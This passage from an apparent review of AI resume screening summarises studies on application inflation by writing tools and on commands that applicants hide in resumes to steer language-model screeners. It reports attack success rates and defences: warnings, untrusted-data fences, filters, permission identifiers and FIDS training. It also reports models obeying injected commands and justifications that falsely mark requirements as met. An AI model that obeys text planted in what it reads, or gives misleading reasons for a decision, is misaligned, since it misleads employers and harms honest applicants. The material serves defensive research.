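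(learning's gain on the resume / rewording's gain) + (learning's gain on the test / memorizing's gain) ≥ 1

Here the sum is 2/3 + 2/3, or 1.33. If a writing tool lets the applicant gain 20 resume points an hour, the sum falls to 2/20 + 2/3, or 0.77. Instead of learning for an hour, the applicant can then reword for 6 minutes and memorize for 40, get the same two scores and have 14 minutes left. No rule that rewards higher scores can make learning worthwhile in that case.

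This result assumes that scores can rise without limit. A real resume score has a maximum, and an applicant who reached it quickly might have time left to learn. The employer could also use a test that people can't game. If learning is the fastest way to raise the test score, the second fraction is at least 1 and the condition holds however easy rewording becomes.

Both papers argue that secrecy is not a reliable defence, because people can work out a rule by watching its decisions. Kleinberg and Raghavan add that secrecy favours insiders. Still, most applicants know less about the rule than these models assume. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) extends Kleinberg and Raghavan's approach to people who may not fully understand the rule. Someone who doesn't know the passing score may inflate their application to be safe, even if their true score is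 high enough.

### When inflation is almost free

If a writing tool cuts the cost of inflating an application from 0.1 to 0.01 per point, anyone less than 100 points below the bar will inflate theirs. On a scale from 0 to 100, that includes nearly everyone, and no bar can separate qualified applicants from the rest.

Real tools can raise a score by only a limited amount, so their effect on selection depends on which applicants benefit. If a free tool adds ten points to every resume, the employer can move the bar from 70 to 80 and select the same people as before. If only half the applicants have the tool, the employer makes the same 125 errors as when half were willing to inflate. At a bar of 80, the qualified people it wrongly rejects are those without the tool.

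A tool may also help weak writers most. Suppose it raises one applicant's score from 60 to 80 and another's from 78 to 84. The better applicant is still ahead, but by 4 points instead of 18. If single scores vary with a standard deviation of 5 points, as in the earlier example, the weaker applicant will come out ahead in about 29% of comparisons, up from less than 1%.

Economists explain the value of a well-written application with signaling theory, which goes back to Michael Spence. The effort put into an application can reveal ability if writing well is easier for capable people, because they will then do more of it. A writing tool that makes it equally easy for everyone removes that difference, so the employer learns less from the application.

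### Evidence from Freelancer.com

Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied this on Freelancer.com, a site where employers post short jobs and workers send a price and a brief proposal similar to a cover letter. The data cover about 61,000 coding jobs and 2.7 million applications from January 2021 to July 2024. ChatGPT came out midway through, in November 2022, and in April 2023 the site added a proposal-writing tool for some paying members.

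The researchers had a language model, Llama 4 Maverick, grade proposals on nine questions. Five were about whether the worker had engaged with the particular job. These counted double, but a proposal nearly identical to another from the same worker got no credit on them. The other four covered relevant skills, experience, clear English and professional tone. The total, from 0 to 18, is the tailoring score. In the table, the later tailoring figures come mainly from applications sent after March 2024.

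| | Before ChatGPT | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Applications per job | 29 | 63 |
| Average tailoring score | 5.2 | 7.5 |
| Average tailoring score with the site's AI tool | – | 11.9 |
| Price cut with the same effect on hiring as one standard deviation more tailoring | $26 | $15 |
| Increase in the chance of getting hired for three more points of tailoring | 30–40% | About 10% |

Before ChatGPT, workers who spent longer on a proposal tailored it better, although the average proposal took only about a minute and a half. Among workers who got the job, each extra point of tailoring was associated with a 1.7-percentage-point higher chance of finishing it with a five-star rating. After ChatGPT's release, tailoring no longer predicted good work. Proposals written with the site's tool got lower tailoring scores when workers spent longer on them.

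Employers seem to have noticed, since they gave less weight to tailoring soon after ChatGPT came out, and less still after the site added its tool. Galdin and Silbert's grader, a language model that compares an application with a job description, gave proposals from the AI tool more than twice the old average score. Unlike employers, a screener with similar instructions would keep giving them high scores until someone changed the instructions.

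The 19% drop in hiring mentioned earlier comes from a simulation and applies to the most capable fifth of workers, while the least capable fifth are hired 14% more often. Galdin and Silbert used data from before ChatGPT to estimate each worker's ability and the lowest price they would accept for the job. They then simulated a market in which proposals carry no information and employers rely on price, reputation and a few other details.

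Good workers lose out partly because they tend to need higher pay, so they struggle to compete on price. Workers in the top fifth for both ability and cost get 24% fewer jobs. Overall hiring barely changes in the simulation, and average pay falls by 5%. Employers are slightly better off because they save more on pay than they lose by hiring weaker workers.

The simulation may overstate what has happened so far, since employers still gave some weight to tailoring in 2024. Actual winning prices fell by about 5%, but so did prices in general. The results are also hard to apply to ordinary jobs with fixed salaries, where applicants don't compete on price. Employers there might rely more on past job titles or interviews, with different effects on who gets hired.

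### Who had the tool, and who lost from it

Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied the launch of the site's tool more closely, using 5.8 million applications for programming and internet marketing jobs from January to September 2023. Only workers on certain paid plans could use the tool, so they could compare changes in those workers' applications with changes in everyone else's. They measured tailoring by the similarity of TF-IDF word counts, the same kind of matching that simple screeners use.

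Using the tool raised tailoring by 1.31 standard deviations. Workers who had written the least tailored letters gained the most from access. Access also seemed to raise the chance of an employer contacting the worker by about 5%, but Cui and colleagues warn that this estimate is not robust.

After the tool launched, the correlation between tailoring a letter and getting a reply fell by 52%. It also fell for letters written without the tool, because employers couldn't tell which letters had been written with it. Workers who still tailored each letter by hand therefore got less credit for doing so.

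The correlation between replies and the site's reputation score rose by 22%. Reputation is harder to fake, but it depends on past work on the site, so this change could hurt capable newcomers. Cui and colleagues found no change in overall hiring, completed jobs or pay, though they followed the market for only five months after the launch. Both papers study the same site and tool, so they are not independent evidence about hiring elsewhere.

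### Can writing help reveal ability?

Bad writing can also hide ability. An employer may overlook a good designer whose profile is hard to follow, and correcting the text would then help them both. *Algorithmic Writing Assistance on Jobseekers' Resumes Increases Hires* (van Inwegen, Munyikwa and Horton, 2023) calls this the "clarity view", in contrast to the "signaling view" that good writing is itself evidence of ability.

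They tested it in a field experiment in 2021, before ChatGPT, on a large online job market. The site randomly gave about half of 480,948 new jobseekers a program that suggested corrections to spelling, grammar and style. Among the 194,700 who completed a profile and got the site's approval, 3.34% of those with the program found work within a month, compared with 3.09% of those without it. That is a relative increase of 8% (95% confidence interval 3% to 13%).

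If the program had misled employers into hiring worse workers, the workers' ratings should have fallen. The average ratings were almost identical, at 8.84 out of 10 with the program and 8.835 without it. This is encouraging, but the average is not a very sensitive test. Only about one in 13 of the hired workers who had the program would not have been hired without it. If each of those workers had been rated a full point lower, the average would have fallen by only about 0.07, which is within the margin of error. The researchers estimate that they would probably have detected much smaller differences, which seems optimistic.

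These results can be reconciled with those from Freelancer.com. A spelling checker corrects a general profile, while the later tool writes a new letter for each job. In Galdin and Silbert's early data, employers favoured workers who scored well on the five questions about the specific job, but scores on the four general questions had no detectable effect. Correcting the English would therefore have left most of the useful signal in place.

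It's also unclear how much of the benefit would carry over to language-model screeners. They can usually understand a misspelled resume, so they may need less help than a busy person.

More recent evidence is mixed. *Labor market signals* (2026) reports two field experiments in which language models improved cover letters, especially those of weaker applicants. The improved letters didn't lead to more interviews, because the gains were mostly in standard passages that matter less to recruiters. When recruiters learned that applicants were using language models, they placed more value on good letters written by people. *Does AI Cheapen Talk?* (Cowgill, Hernandez-Lagos and Wright, 2026) uses a theoretical model to show that applicants' access to AI can increase or decrease an employer's mistakes. An employer can find out which applies by checking whether its scores still predict how well people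 do the job.

### Scoring two versions of every resume

If some applicants have better writing tools than others, the employer could give everyone the same help. Cohen, Hsieh and colleagues (2025) propose this in *Two Tickets are Better than One*. The employer has a language model rewrite every resume it receives, scores both versions and keeps the higher score. (This is a different team from the one that tested models on overstated resumes.)

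The idea of having employers rewrite resumes came from a small test in which several models rewrote 50 qualified and 50 unqualified resumes. For a product manager job, the best models raised unqualified applicants' scores to about the level of qualified applicants whose resumes had not been rewritten. Rewriting a resume a second time changed little, so an employer's rewrite should help applicants without a good tool more than those who have already used one.

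The theory divides a resume into fundamental features, such as skills and years of experience, and style features, such as grammar and vocabulary. It makes several assumptions:

- Rewriting replaces the style and leaves the fundamentals alone.
- Applicants with better and worse tools are equally qualified on average.
- Applicants know which of their versions will score higher, and send that one.
- The employer sets the lowest bar that no unqualified applicant can pass.

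Suppose someone's original resume would fail. Let *a* be the chance that the applicant's own rewrite passes and *e* the chance that the employer's does. With two versions,

chance of passing = 1 − (1 − *a*) × (1 − *e*)

If *a* is 0.6 with a good tool and 0.2 with a poor one, the gap is 0.4. If *e* is 0.5, the employer's rewrite raises these chances to 0.8 and 0.6, and the gap falls to 0.2. In general, the rewrite multiplies the gap by 1 − *e*.

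Cohen and colleagues prove that, for any given resume, the second version never widens the gap between the groups. It also follows that neither group's qualified applicants become less likely to pass. Both results require the bar to stay where it was, which is guaranteed if the employer's tool is no better than the best one applicants use. In that case, the bar already keeps out unqualified people with the best available wording, so the second version doesn't let in any more of them. With a stronger tool, the employer might have to raise the bar and lose some of the benefit.

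The researchers tested the scheme on 520 real resumes, half from designers and half from project managers. A resume counted as qualified if its occupation matched the job. Half the applicants could use GPT-4o, the model the employer used, while the rest had a weaker model or none. The table shows the percentage of qualified applicants who passed and the gap between the two groups in percentage points.

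| Job | Weaker group's tool | Passed, one version | Passed, two versions | Gap, one version | Gap, two versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project manager | None | 11% | 14% | 10 | 5 |
| Project manager | GPT-3.5 | 9% | 11% | 9 | 8 |
| Project manager | GPT-4o mini | 12% | 13% | 4 | 3 |
| Designer | None | 22% | 38% | 27 | 1 |
| Designer | GPT-3.5 | 26% | 30% | 15 | 8 |
| Designer | GPT-4o mini | 33% | 36% | 0 | 1 |

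The scheme helped most when the weaker group had no tool. When that group had GPT-4o mini, which was free at the time, there was hardly any gap to close. Even with two versions, the system rejected at least 62% of qualified applicants because its cutoff was strict. The scoring program relied on word similarity, so a language-model screener might respond differently to the rewrites.

Cohen and colleagues also proved that repeating the employer's rewrite many times shrinks the gap toward zero if the employer's tool is at least as good as any applicant's. But if the bar is imperfect, each repeat gives unqualified applicants another chance to pass. An unqualified applicant with a 5% chance of passing on each independent try would have about a 40% chance of passing at least once in ten tries.

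Under the theory's assumptions, the employer could close the gap at once by scoring only its own rewrite, since the applicant's style would then have no effect. The researchers keep the submitted version because rewriting sometimes lowers a score. An employer would have to decide whether protecting applicants whose scores would fall is worth leaving part of the gap.

None of this deals with false claims. The theory assumes that applicants leave their skills and experience unchanged because employers may blacklist people who lie. If the purchasing assistant claims four years of experience instead of two, the employer's model will improve the prose of both that application and an honest competitor's, but it will leave the two extra years in place.

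The employer's model could also add false claims, as the writing tool in Takano's test did even under strict instructions. Cohen and colleagues told their models not to add facts and found no invented facts in the sample they checked by hand. An employer that used the scheme would need to compare each rewrite with the original, or it might interview people for skills they never claimed.

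## Keeping applicant text from acting as instructions

Some applicants write commands to the screener in their resumes. A detector like the one Augey and colleagues built for Indeed can catch most of these commands before scoring, but a few will still reach the model. Employers therefore also need the model to treat everything in a resume, including any commands, as material to judge.

### Why a model may obey a resume

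A language model has no division between instructions and data. It receives the employer's instructions, the job description and the resume as one sequence of text and produces a likely continuation. If a sentence in the resume looks like an instruction, the likely continuation may be to follow it. A payroll program, by contrast, has its instructions in its code and handles an employee's name as data, so entering a request for a raise in the name field doesn't change anyone's salary.

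Developers try to keep instructions and applicant text separate with role tags, which label each piece of text as coming from the developer, the user or another source. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) examines why this often fails. In training conversations, tags and style always go together (text with a user's tag also reads like a user's question), so a model can learn to recognize a role by its style.

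To separate the effects of tags and style, the researchers wrapped identical passages of ordinary text in five different role tags. They then trained probes, simple programs that use a model's internal activity to identify which role it has assigned to a piece of text. Because only the tags varied, the probes could not learn to rely on style. When the researchers applied the probes to text whose tag and style conflicted, style influenced the assigned role more than the tag did. Text that imitates a more privileged role can therefore gain that role's authority.

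A model may in the same way give a resume paragraph the employer's authority if the paragraph reads like a notice from the employer. This could explain why false requirements were usually the most effective hidden text in the experiments by Mu and colleagues, though they did not examine the models' internals.

### A warning in the prompt

The easiest defence to add is a sentence in the employer's instructions. Mu and colleagues told their models to give the lowest grade to any candidate who was trying to cheat. This lowered the attack success rate in all 48 combinations of model setting and hidden text, by 1 to 75 percentage points. With GPT-4o mini, the success rate of invented experience fell from 40.0% to 1.3%. With GPT-5 at minimal reasoning, the warning cut the success rate of commands from 82.6% to 8.4%, but that of invented experience only from 99.6% to 85.9%. With Qwen3 8B without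 reasoning, it barely reduced the success rate of commands.

This warning instructs the model to punish cheating, so if it wrongly flags an honest applicant, it will reject that person. An employer could instead instruct the model to ignore any commands in a resume and judge the rest as usual. Akdemir and Levy, in *Understanding and Defending Against Resume-Based Prompt Injections in HR AI*, prefer this approach because some applicants may not know their resume contains a command. A writing tool could have added it without their permission.

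Akdemir and Levy of Indeed tested how the wording and position of a warning affect how well it works. Their screener gave each of an employer's criteria a label from 0 (no evidence in the resume) to 4. They inserted ten different commands into resumes and tried each with 24 combinations of prompt and answer format on five OpenAI models, for a total of 1,200 tests. Each test used the same 50 pairs of job and applicant, with 485 criteria in total. A command succeeded if it reduced the share of 0 labels by a statistically significant amount.

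The table shows the share of successful commands for six of the prompts. In all six, the resume arrived in the type of message used for content fetched by software. The tags in the table surround the resume and job description and label them as untrusted.

| What the prompt contained | Labels only | Labels and a report of any attempted manipulation |
|---|---|---|
| No tags or warning | 54% | 34% |
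| Tags alone | 48% | 30% |
| Tags and a warning about fetched content | 40% | 24% |
| Tags and a warning that explains them | 30% | 14% |
| Tags and a warning that this resume contains an attack | 22% | 12% |
| The same, with the warning right beside the resume | 12% | 12% |

Tags did little until the prompt explained what they meant. The best prompt put the resume in a user message, with tags and the strongest warning both before and after it. Only 4% of commands succeeded against this prompt, all of them on GPT-4.1 nano, the smallest model.

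The choice of model mattered just as much. Across all the prompts, commands succeeded in 52% of tests with GPT-4.1 mini and in under 1% with o4-mini, a reasoning model. A command that claimed the chief executive's backing worked in 47% of tests, while a plea about the applicant's charity work worked in 8%.

These percentages are shares of tests, not of applicants. Akdemir and Levy set a strict threshold because they made many comparisons. If about a third of the criteria had a 0 label at the start, as in their full dataset, that share had to fall by roughly 10 percentage points for the command to pass. A command could therefore have improved several labels per hundred and still have failed the test.

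The strongest warning tells the model that the applicant is cheating, even if they are honest. Akdemir and Levy saw no drawback for four of the five models, but o4-mini sometimes refused to answer. They measured only the change in 0 labels that the commands caused, so it is unclear whether the accusation made the models harsher on honest applicants.

### Marking the resume as data

Roy and colleagues tested more thorough ways of marking applicant text on four models. They placed commands at the top, middle or end of a resume. Some commands dictated the decision, some claimed that an administrator had approved an exception, and some told the model to accept weaker evidence. The researchers presented the resumes in five ways:

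- as ordinary text
- with a warning that a resume is evidence and never a source of instructions
- with the warning and a marker at each end of the resume
- with the warning and a symbol in place of the spaces between words, so that every phrase carries a sign of its origin
- with the warning and the whole resume in an encoding that the model has to decode

According to the paper's introduction, these measures cut compliance from about 96% to below 6%, but the results vary by model. Without protection, three of the four models often obeyed commands in applicant text. The warning alone stopped every observed attack on GPT-OSS-120B. MiniMax-M3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro became much safer when the researchers combined the warning with symbols between words, but Nemotron-3-Ultra still obeyed commands.

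The 96% figure probably describes the most vulnerable model or set of conditions. It can't be an average over all four models if one of them rarely complied, because that model would have had to comply 84% of the time even if the other three always did. An employer should test its own model instead of expecting a rate below 6%.

Roy and colleagues did not test whether the changes affect how well a model assesses honest resumes. Encoding the whole document seems riskiest because a decoding mistake could lose a real qualification.

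### Filters and a fence

Barach (2026), in *ResumeShield*, combines marking with filters. The software processes a resume in four stages:

1. It keeps only the text that would appear on the page, and drops hidden elements, comments and metadata.
2. It deletes invisible characters and replaces letters from other alphabets that look like Latin ones.
3. It removes phrases that match a list of known commands and leaves a note where each one was.
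4. It puts the remaining text inside a fence, a pair of markers that the employer's instructions describe as enclosing untrusted data.

Before the last stage, the software deletes any copies of the markers from the resume. Otherwise an applicant could write the closing marker and put a command after it, outside the marked text.

Barach tested the software on 104 short artificial documents, of which 72 contained commands. Half the commands used well-known phrasing, and half were reworded to avoid the filter. An attack counted only if the screener followed the command, raised the score by more than 10 points out of 100, or moved the applicant into the top category, compared with the same resume without the command. This is a better test than counting commands in the text, because a command that has no effect on the model does the employer no harm.

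| Defence | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Removing known commands | 61.1% |
| Removing text that is not on the page | 33.3% |
| All three filters | 16.7% |
| Fence alone | 0% |
| Filters and fence | 0% |

Twelve of the 36 reworded commands got past all three filters, and no other attacks did. A separate detector, which looks for both suspicious wording and signs of hiding, found all of the well-known commands and 32 of the 36 reworded ones. The four it missed were in plain view on the page. Barach argues that cheats can therefore escape detection only by leaving a command where a recruiter might read it. That argument is reasonable if recruiters open the resumes of the people they shortlist, but a command's visibility offers less protection if they read only the model's summary.

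The fence's perfect result is weak evidence. Barach's screener was a simple program, not a language model, and its rules guaranteed a rate of 0% because it always obeyed commands outside the fence and never obeyed those inside. Barach acknowledges this and expects real models to do worse, but maintains that the ranking of the defences, with the fence ahead of the filters, should carry over.

The fence alone could stop fewer attacks than the filters alone. If a real model obeyed 20% of the commands inside a fence, 20% of attacks would succeed. With the filters, at most 16.7% would succeed, even if the model obeyed every command they missed. A rate of 20% is plausible because unexplained tags stopped few attacks in Akdemir and Levy's tests. Using both defences is safer. If they failed independently, only about 3% of attacks would succeed.

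The filters are real code, so their results are more informative, though the documents averaged only 462 characters and none were PDFs. The detector flagged none of the 32 clean resumes, but with a sample this small, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 9%.

### Permissions outside the resume

A company may want its screener to accept some instructions that change a decision. For example, it might allow a human resources administrator, but not an ordinary recruiter, to waive a requirement for one applicant. Refusing every such request would block legitimate exceptions, but accepting them all would let anyone exploit the screener by claiming to be an administrator.

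Roy and colleagues had the software check the identity of the user making the request and pass an identifier for that user to the model, separately from anything a person has written. Someone can copy the identifier into a request or a resume, but the employer instructs the model that the copy has no authority.

In tests on 56 resumes, a user without permission asked four models to drop a requirement and shortlist the applicant. When the prompt contained only the hiring rule, the models complied 65% of the time. Compliance fell to 6% when the prompt either banned all changes or listed who could make them. Putting symbols between the words of the request lowered it further, to about 1%. With both permissions and symbols, three of the four models still carried out every request from an authorized administrator.

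Employees made these requests, but applicants can try the same trick by writing in a resume that an administrator has approved an exception. The model can use the identifier to detect such false claims.

The permissions are still part of the model's prompt, though, so the model may not follow them. A safer design handles exceptions in ordinary code, as Roy and colleagues recommend for actions with serious consequences. For example, the software could let only a logged-in administrator waive a requirement, by ticking a box, so that the model could not waive it. A command in the application could still cause the model to report that the applicant meets the requirement.

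### When the reasons change with the decision

Recruiters often see a model's reasons alongside its decision and might hope to notice an attack in those reasons. Roy and colleagues compared the models' answers with and without requests from unauthorized users or commands in resumes. They looked at 2,191 cases in which the model's normal decision was the opposite of what the attacker wanted.

The attack reversed the decision in 93 cases, or 4.2%. The rate ranged from 1.3% for GPT-OSS-120B to 7.9% for MiniMax-M3. In all 93, the model's justification contained a new error. In one, the model changed its decision from reject to shortlist and a missing requirement from "not met" to "met", with a matching explanation. A recruiter who read only that explanation would see a consistent case for an interview. In other cases, the reasons contradicted the decision, and a careful reader could notice the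 contradiction.

The justification also acquired an error in 8 of the 2,098 cases where the decision stayed the same. This is rare, but a test that checks only decisions can miss some of an attack's effects. If the employer keeps the model's reasons on record, or another program uses them to compute a score, a false "met" could cause harm later.

### Training a model to notice foreign instructions

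Prompts and markers leave the model unchanged, but training can teach it which text to obey. Mu and colleagues developed FIDS (Foreign Instruction Detection through Separation), a method that doesn't require resumes.

They started with 10,000 examples from UltraChat, a large collection of conversations on general subjects. Each example has an instruction and some accompanying text, much as a screener has job requirements and a resume. The researchers split the text into sentences, took an unrelated instruction from another example and inserted it at a random point between two sentences. If the original text is *D*, with *m* sentences, and the foreign instruction *I* goes in after sentence *k*, the new text is

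*D*′ = (sentences 1 to *k* of *D*) + *I* + (sentences *k* + 1 to *m* of *D*)

The inserted instructions were harmless, such as a request for a list of smartphone features in a passage about aircraft parts. The model therefore had to learn to recognize instructions that didn't belong in the passage, because it couldn't identify them by malicious language.

The researchers paired each example with a response that points out the foreign instruction without following it. The paper is inconsistent about whether the response then answers the original question or notifies the user without completing the task. The sample response ends by asking the user for clarification. A screener has to return a grade, so an employer would need to decide how to handle an applicant whose resume triggers such a response.

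Training changed only a small set of weights added to the original model, which keeps the cost down. The next table gives the attack success rate for each kind of hidden text. The results appear to be for Qwen3 8B without reasoning, since its acceptance rate elsewhere in the paper matches the one for this experiment.

| Hidden text | No defence | Warning | FIDS | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keywords | 16.3% | 7.9% | 12.3% | 6.6% |
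| Invented experience | 41.1% | 21.0% | 24.5% | 7.0% |
| Command | 30.6% | 18.8% | 16.0% | 9.1% |
| False requirements | 80.9% | 80.7% | 54.6% | 41.1% |

FIDS worked better than the warning on attacks that contain instructions, such as commands and false requirements. The warning worked better on keywords and invented experience, which are mostly claims. This makes sense because the warning mentions cheating in general, whereas FIDS teaches the model to look for instructions. The warning had almost no effect on false requirements, perhaps because they read like messages from the employer rather than an applicant's attempt to cheat. With both defences, false requirements still worked in two cases out of five.

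FIDS was most effective against attacks at the end of the resume, where it cut their average success rate from 52% to 20%. At the start of the "About" section, it cut the rate only from 39% to 31%. The reason is unclear, since the training examples had foreign instructions at random points.

Employers that rent a model from another company may be unable to train it this way. They then depend on the developer's training, which they can test but not change.

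### The cost to honest applicants

Mu and colleagues also ran the defences on unaltered applications and counted how many the model graded as a potential or strong match.

| Defence | Applications accepted | Share of the original acceptances lost | Average fall in attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.2% | – | – |
| Warning | 33.7% | 27% | 10.1 points |
| FIDS | 35.9% | 22% | 15.4 points |
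| Both | 26.8% | 42% | 26.3 points |

These losses are large when few applicants cheat. Suppose 10 of 1,000 applicants hide text, split evenly among the four kinds. Using both defences would stop two or three of them from getting a higher grade, but about 190 of the other 990 applicants would no longer be accepted.

Mu and colleagues describe the lost acceptances as an increase in false rejections of legitimate candidates, but nobody had shown that the applicants were qualified. They were LinkedIn users whom an embedding model had paired with plausible vacancies. The three people who graded a sample of the pairs mostly disagreed, and when they agreed, it was usually to reject the applicant. Three language models accepted 20%, 46% and 80% of the same 463 applications. Some of the people who lost an acceptance were probably unsuitable, so the true number of false rejections could be much lower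 than the table suggests.

The drop is still a bad sign. An unaltered profile contains no hidden text for a defence to catch, so a good defence should not change its grade. The defences seem to have made the model stricter with everyone. This may also explain some of the fall in attack success, because a model that gives fewer high grades will also give fewer to people who cheat.

General strictness matters less if the employer ranks applicants and interviews the top 20, because taking five points off everyone leaves the order unchanged. It matters more with a fixed cut-off or a few broad grades, as in this experiment. Researchers could measure false rejections properly by running the same defences on artificial resumes that meet every requirement, like those Castleman and colleagues created.

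### False claims are still data

Most hidden text in real resumes contains claims rather than commands, and these defences are less effective against it. FIDS lowered the success rate of hidden keywords by only 4 percentage points. The warning worked better, though the labels describing the text as hidden may have helped.

An employer can remove hidden lists by extracting only the text that appears on the page, as ResumeShield does. But an applicant can then put the same false list in the visible skills section. Barach leaves visible false claims out of the benchmark because separating instructions from data can't solve that problem.

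Suppose the purchasing assistant adds "advanced SQL" to that section without knowing the language. The line contains no instructions, claim of special authority or hidden text. A screener that keeps instructions and data perfectly separate will still treat it as evidence about the applicant and raise the score.

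## Scoring on evidence and checking claims

A screener that keeps instructions and data apart still has to score claims such as "advanced SQL" in a skills list. It can give a bare term less credit than a description of work, which should defeat most keyword stuffing. The employer needs information from outside the application to find out whether the description is true.

### Scoring one requirement at a time

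Instead of asking a model for an overall score, the employer splits the job description into requirements and has the model look for evidence of each one. The model copies out every passage that supports a requirement and labels how strong the support is. Ordinary code confirms that the quoted passages occur in the resume, then turns the labels into points. For each skill in the data-analyst job, the rule could be:

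- 10 points if a dated job describes work that used the skill
- 5 points if a dated job describes work that probably used it
- 2 points if the skill appears only in a list
- 0 points if nothing supports it

Only the strongest passage counts. If the passages for a requirement are worth *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on, then

points for the requirement = max(*p*₁, *p*₂, …)

total score = sum of (weight × points) over all requirements

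A fifth mention of SQL therefore adds nothing, provided the model's labels stay the same.

Code should also calculate the years of experience. Someone who held one job from January 2021 to December 2022 and another from January 2022 to December 2023 has three years' experience, although the two jobs add up to four. The code has to count each month once and compare the result with any total the applicant states.

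Adding up points lets a strength in one area make up for a gap in another. If a requirement is essential, the employer needs a separate rule for applicants who don't meet it, such as rejecting them or asking for more information. Roy and colleagues point out that if the employer doesn't state this rule, the model determines how much the requirement matters.

### An illustration with three resumes

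Everything in this example is invented. Three people apply for the data-analyst job, which asks for SQL, dashboards, reporting and three years' experience.

The stuffed resume repeats the three skills in a long list above a two-year job ordering supplies. In the summary, the applicant claims four years of experience. The plain resume describes three years in a purchasing office, where the applicant used SQL to send managers weekly spending figures and drew charts that the managers checked against their budgets. It doesn't contain the words "dashboards" or "reporting". The third applicant has the same background as the first, but invents a three-year project that involved writing SQL queries, building a spending dashboard and reporting to managers every month.

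| | Stuffed | Plain | Invented project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword count (job terms found) | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Overall impression, out of 100 | 70 | 66 | 84 |
| SQL | 2 | 10 | 10 |
| Dashboards | 2 | 5 | 10 |
| Reporting | 2 | 10 | 10 |
| Three years' experience, from job dates | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Total by requirement, out of 40 | 6 | 35 | 40 |

The plain resume ranks last by keyword count and by overall impression, though a different model might not rank it last on impression. Scoring by requirement puts it far ahead of the stuffed resume, whose skills list earns only 2 points per skill and whose job dates contradict its summary. The charts get 5 points because it is unclear whether they were dashboards.

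But the invented project gets full marks and beats the honest applicant. Its quotes all appear in the resume and its dates are consistent. A screener has to treat it like a true account with the same wording. An applicant who learned how the scoring works could replace a skills list with an invented project like this in a few minutes.

Evidence from Freelancer.com suggests that this is a real weakness. The grader that Galdin and Silbert used on proposals already worked much like this. For each question, it was told to find the supporting and missing evidence, ignore the other questions, and give 0, 1 or 2 points. It still gave high scores to proposals from the site's AI tool.

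### Tests of evidence-based scoring

The closest test of the method uses job interview questions. In *When AI Should Not Decide*, Alsayed (2026) had a language model write answers to questions for jobs in software, customer support and operations. Some answers were meant to show good practice, some were meant to show poor practice, and some were meant to give too little information to judge. Each question had three criteria.

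The simplest evaluator gave 1 to 4 points per criterion and averaged them. The others labelled the evidence for each criterion as positive, negative or insufficient. With the quote check added, a fixed rule advanced an answer only if all three criteria had positive evidence with a genuine quote, and rejected it if any criterion had negative evidence with a genuine quote. It marked all other answers "defer", meaning that someone should look further. The table shows results for two sets of 216 answers.

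| Method | Decided, set 1 | Disagreed with answer key, set 1 | Decided, set 2 | Disagreed with answer key, set 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points only | 144 | 9 | 154 | 3 |
| Evidence labels | 198 | 26 | 200 | 9 |
| Labels and quote check | 192 | 26 | 195 | 8 |
| Labels, quote check and agreement across rewordings | 166 | 15 | 184 | 7 |

Neither evidence labels nor points are clearly the better method. Labels led to more disagreements than points, but also to many more decisions. In set 2, the answer key deferred 22 answers. The points method deferred 62, including at least 40 that the key had decided. The labels method deferred only 16, so it decided at least six that the key had deferred.

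The quote check made almost no difference. Across both sets, it removed one of 35 disagreements and caused 11 more deferrals. The model rarely made up quotes. In set 2, 608 of the 614 judgments that needed a quote had one that appeared in the answer. A real quote can still fail to support the label, and text matching can't detect that.

Wording also continued to affect results. Each answer came in three versions that a separate check had judged equivalent, and the strictest method decided a case only if all three got the same result. In set 2, this rule held back 11 more decisions, 10 of which had matched the key. In each of those 10 cases, the evaluator had advanced two versions and deferred the third.

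These results measure agreement between AI systems more than accuracy, because the same family of models wrote the answers and most of the answer key. The rule would also work differently on resumes, where people seldom include evidence against themselves. It would reject hardly anyone and leave a recruiter with many deferred applications.

Models do not always quote as reliably as they did here. *From Unreliable to Usable* (2026) tested three models on extracting facts from reports about cyberattacks. At a strict standard, the cited evidence matched the source only 24% to 40% of the time, mainly because models gave the standard name of a technique where the report described it in ordinary words. A resume screener could likewise return "SQL" as its quote when the applicant wrote "pulled figures from the orders database". The inference may be right, but an exact check would reject the quote,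 and the applicant would lose credit for the skill.

### Small errors add up

*CreateScore* (Roy, 2026; not the Roy who compared six forms of judgment) tested requirement-by-requirement scoring on artificial data-science CVs. Five years' experience was worth 10 of the 30 points. Python and SQL together, cloud platforms, research, and advanced statistical methods were worth five points each. To earn the points for statistical methods, applicants had to name specific ones, since "machine learning" alone earned nothing.

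A small model judged every CV, and a much larger one also judged 61 of them. The two disagreed about whether the applicant met a requirement in 57 of 305 cases, or 18.7%. They gave the same total for only 20 of the 61 CVs, or 33%. This is about what independent disagreements would produce, since the models would then agree on all five requirements for 0.813⁵, or 36%, of CVs. A screener that looks fairly reliable on each requirement can therefore be unreliable on the total.

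The small model also gave higher scores, by 1.8 points on average. One problem with generous scoring is deciding how much credit to give indirect evidence. Of the 200 CVs in the full set, 79 got credit for cloud platforms, 60 of them because the small model inferred the experience from something else. Roy's rule gave inferred and stated skills equal credit. Giving inferred skills half credit would have changed most of those scores.

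*CreateScore* also includes a quote check and a program that compares the years of experience with the graduation date. These raise flags but do not change the score, so the results can't show whether date checks make a screener harder to fool.

Other evidence is limited. *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (2026) reports that a method tying scores to evidence gave steadier scores when researchers reworded the criteria, although the improvements varied by model and dataset. In *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*, a program that matched skills, tasks and years by fixed rules got every comparison right, and its decisions never changed with the presentation. This is weak evidence about real resumes, because the researchers built the test resumes around the phrases the program looked for.

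Giving little credit to terms found only in a list is a recommendation that these experiments did not test. They also did not measure how much counting a skill only once reduces the gain from keyword stuffing. An employer could test both rules by scoring plain resumes and stuffed copies with and without each rule, and could use Castleman and colleagues' unequal pairs to check that criterion validity does not fall.

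### When a date check is wrong

Code can also compare claims with public facts. *Grounded Optimization* includes a list of release years to stop a writing tool from adding software to a job that ended before the software existed. For example, LangChain, a toolkit for building AI applications, cannot appear in a job that ended before 2022. A screener could use the same list to find impossible claims.

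The list also shows how such a check can harm honest applicants. It gives 2022 as the first possible year for retrieval-augmented generation, a way of supplying a language model with documents. Researchers introduced the method under that name in 2020, so an engineer who truthfully reported using it in 2021 would appear to be lying. The earliest users of a technology are the most likely to trigger this error, and they may be the best applicants.

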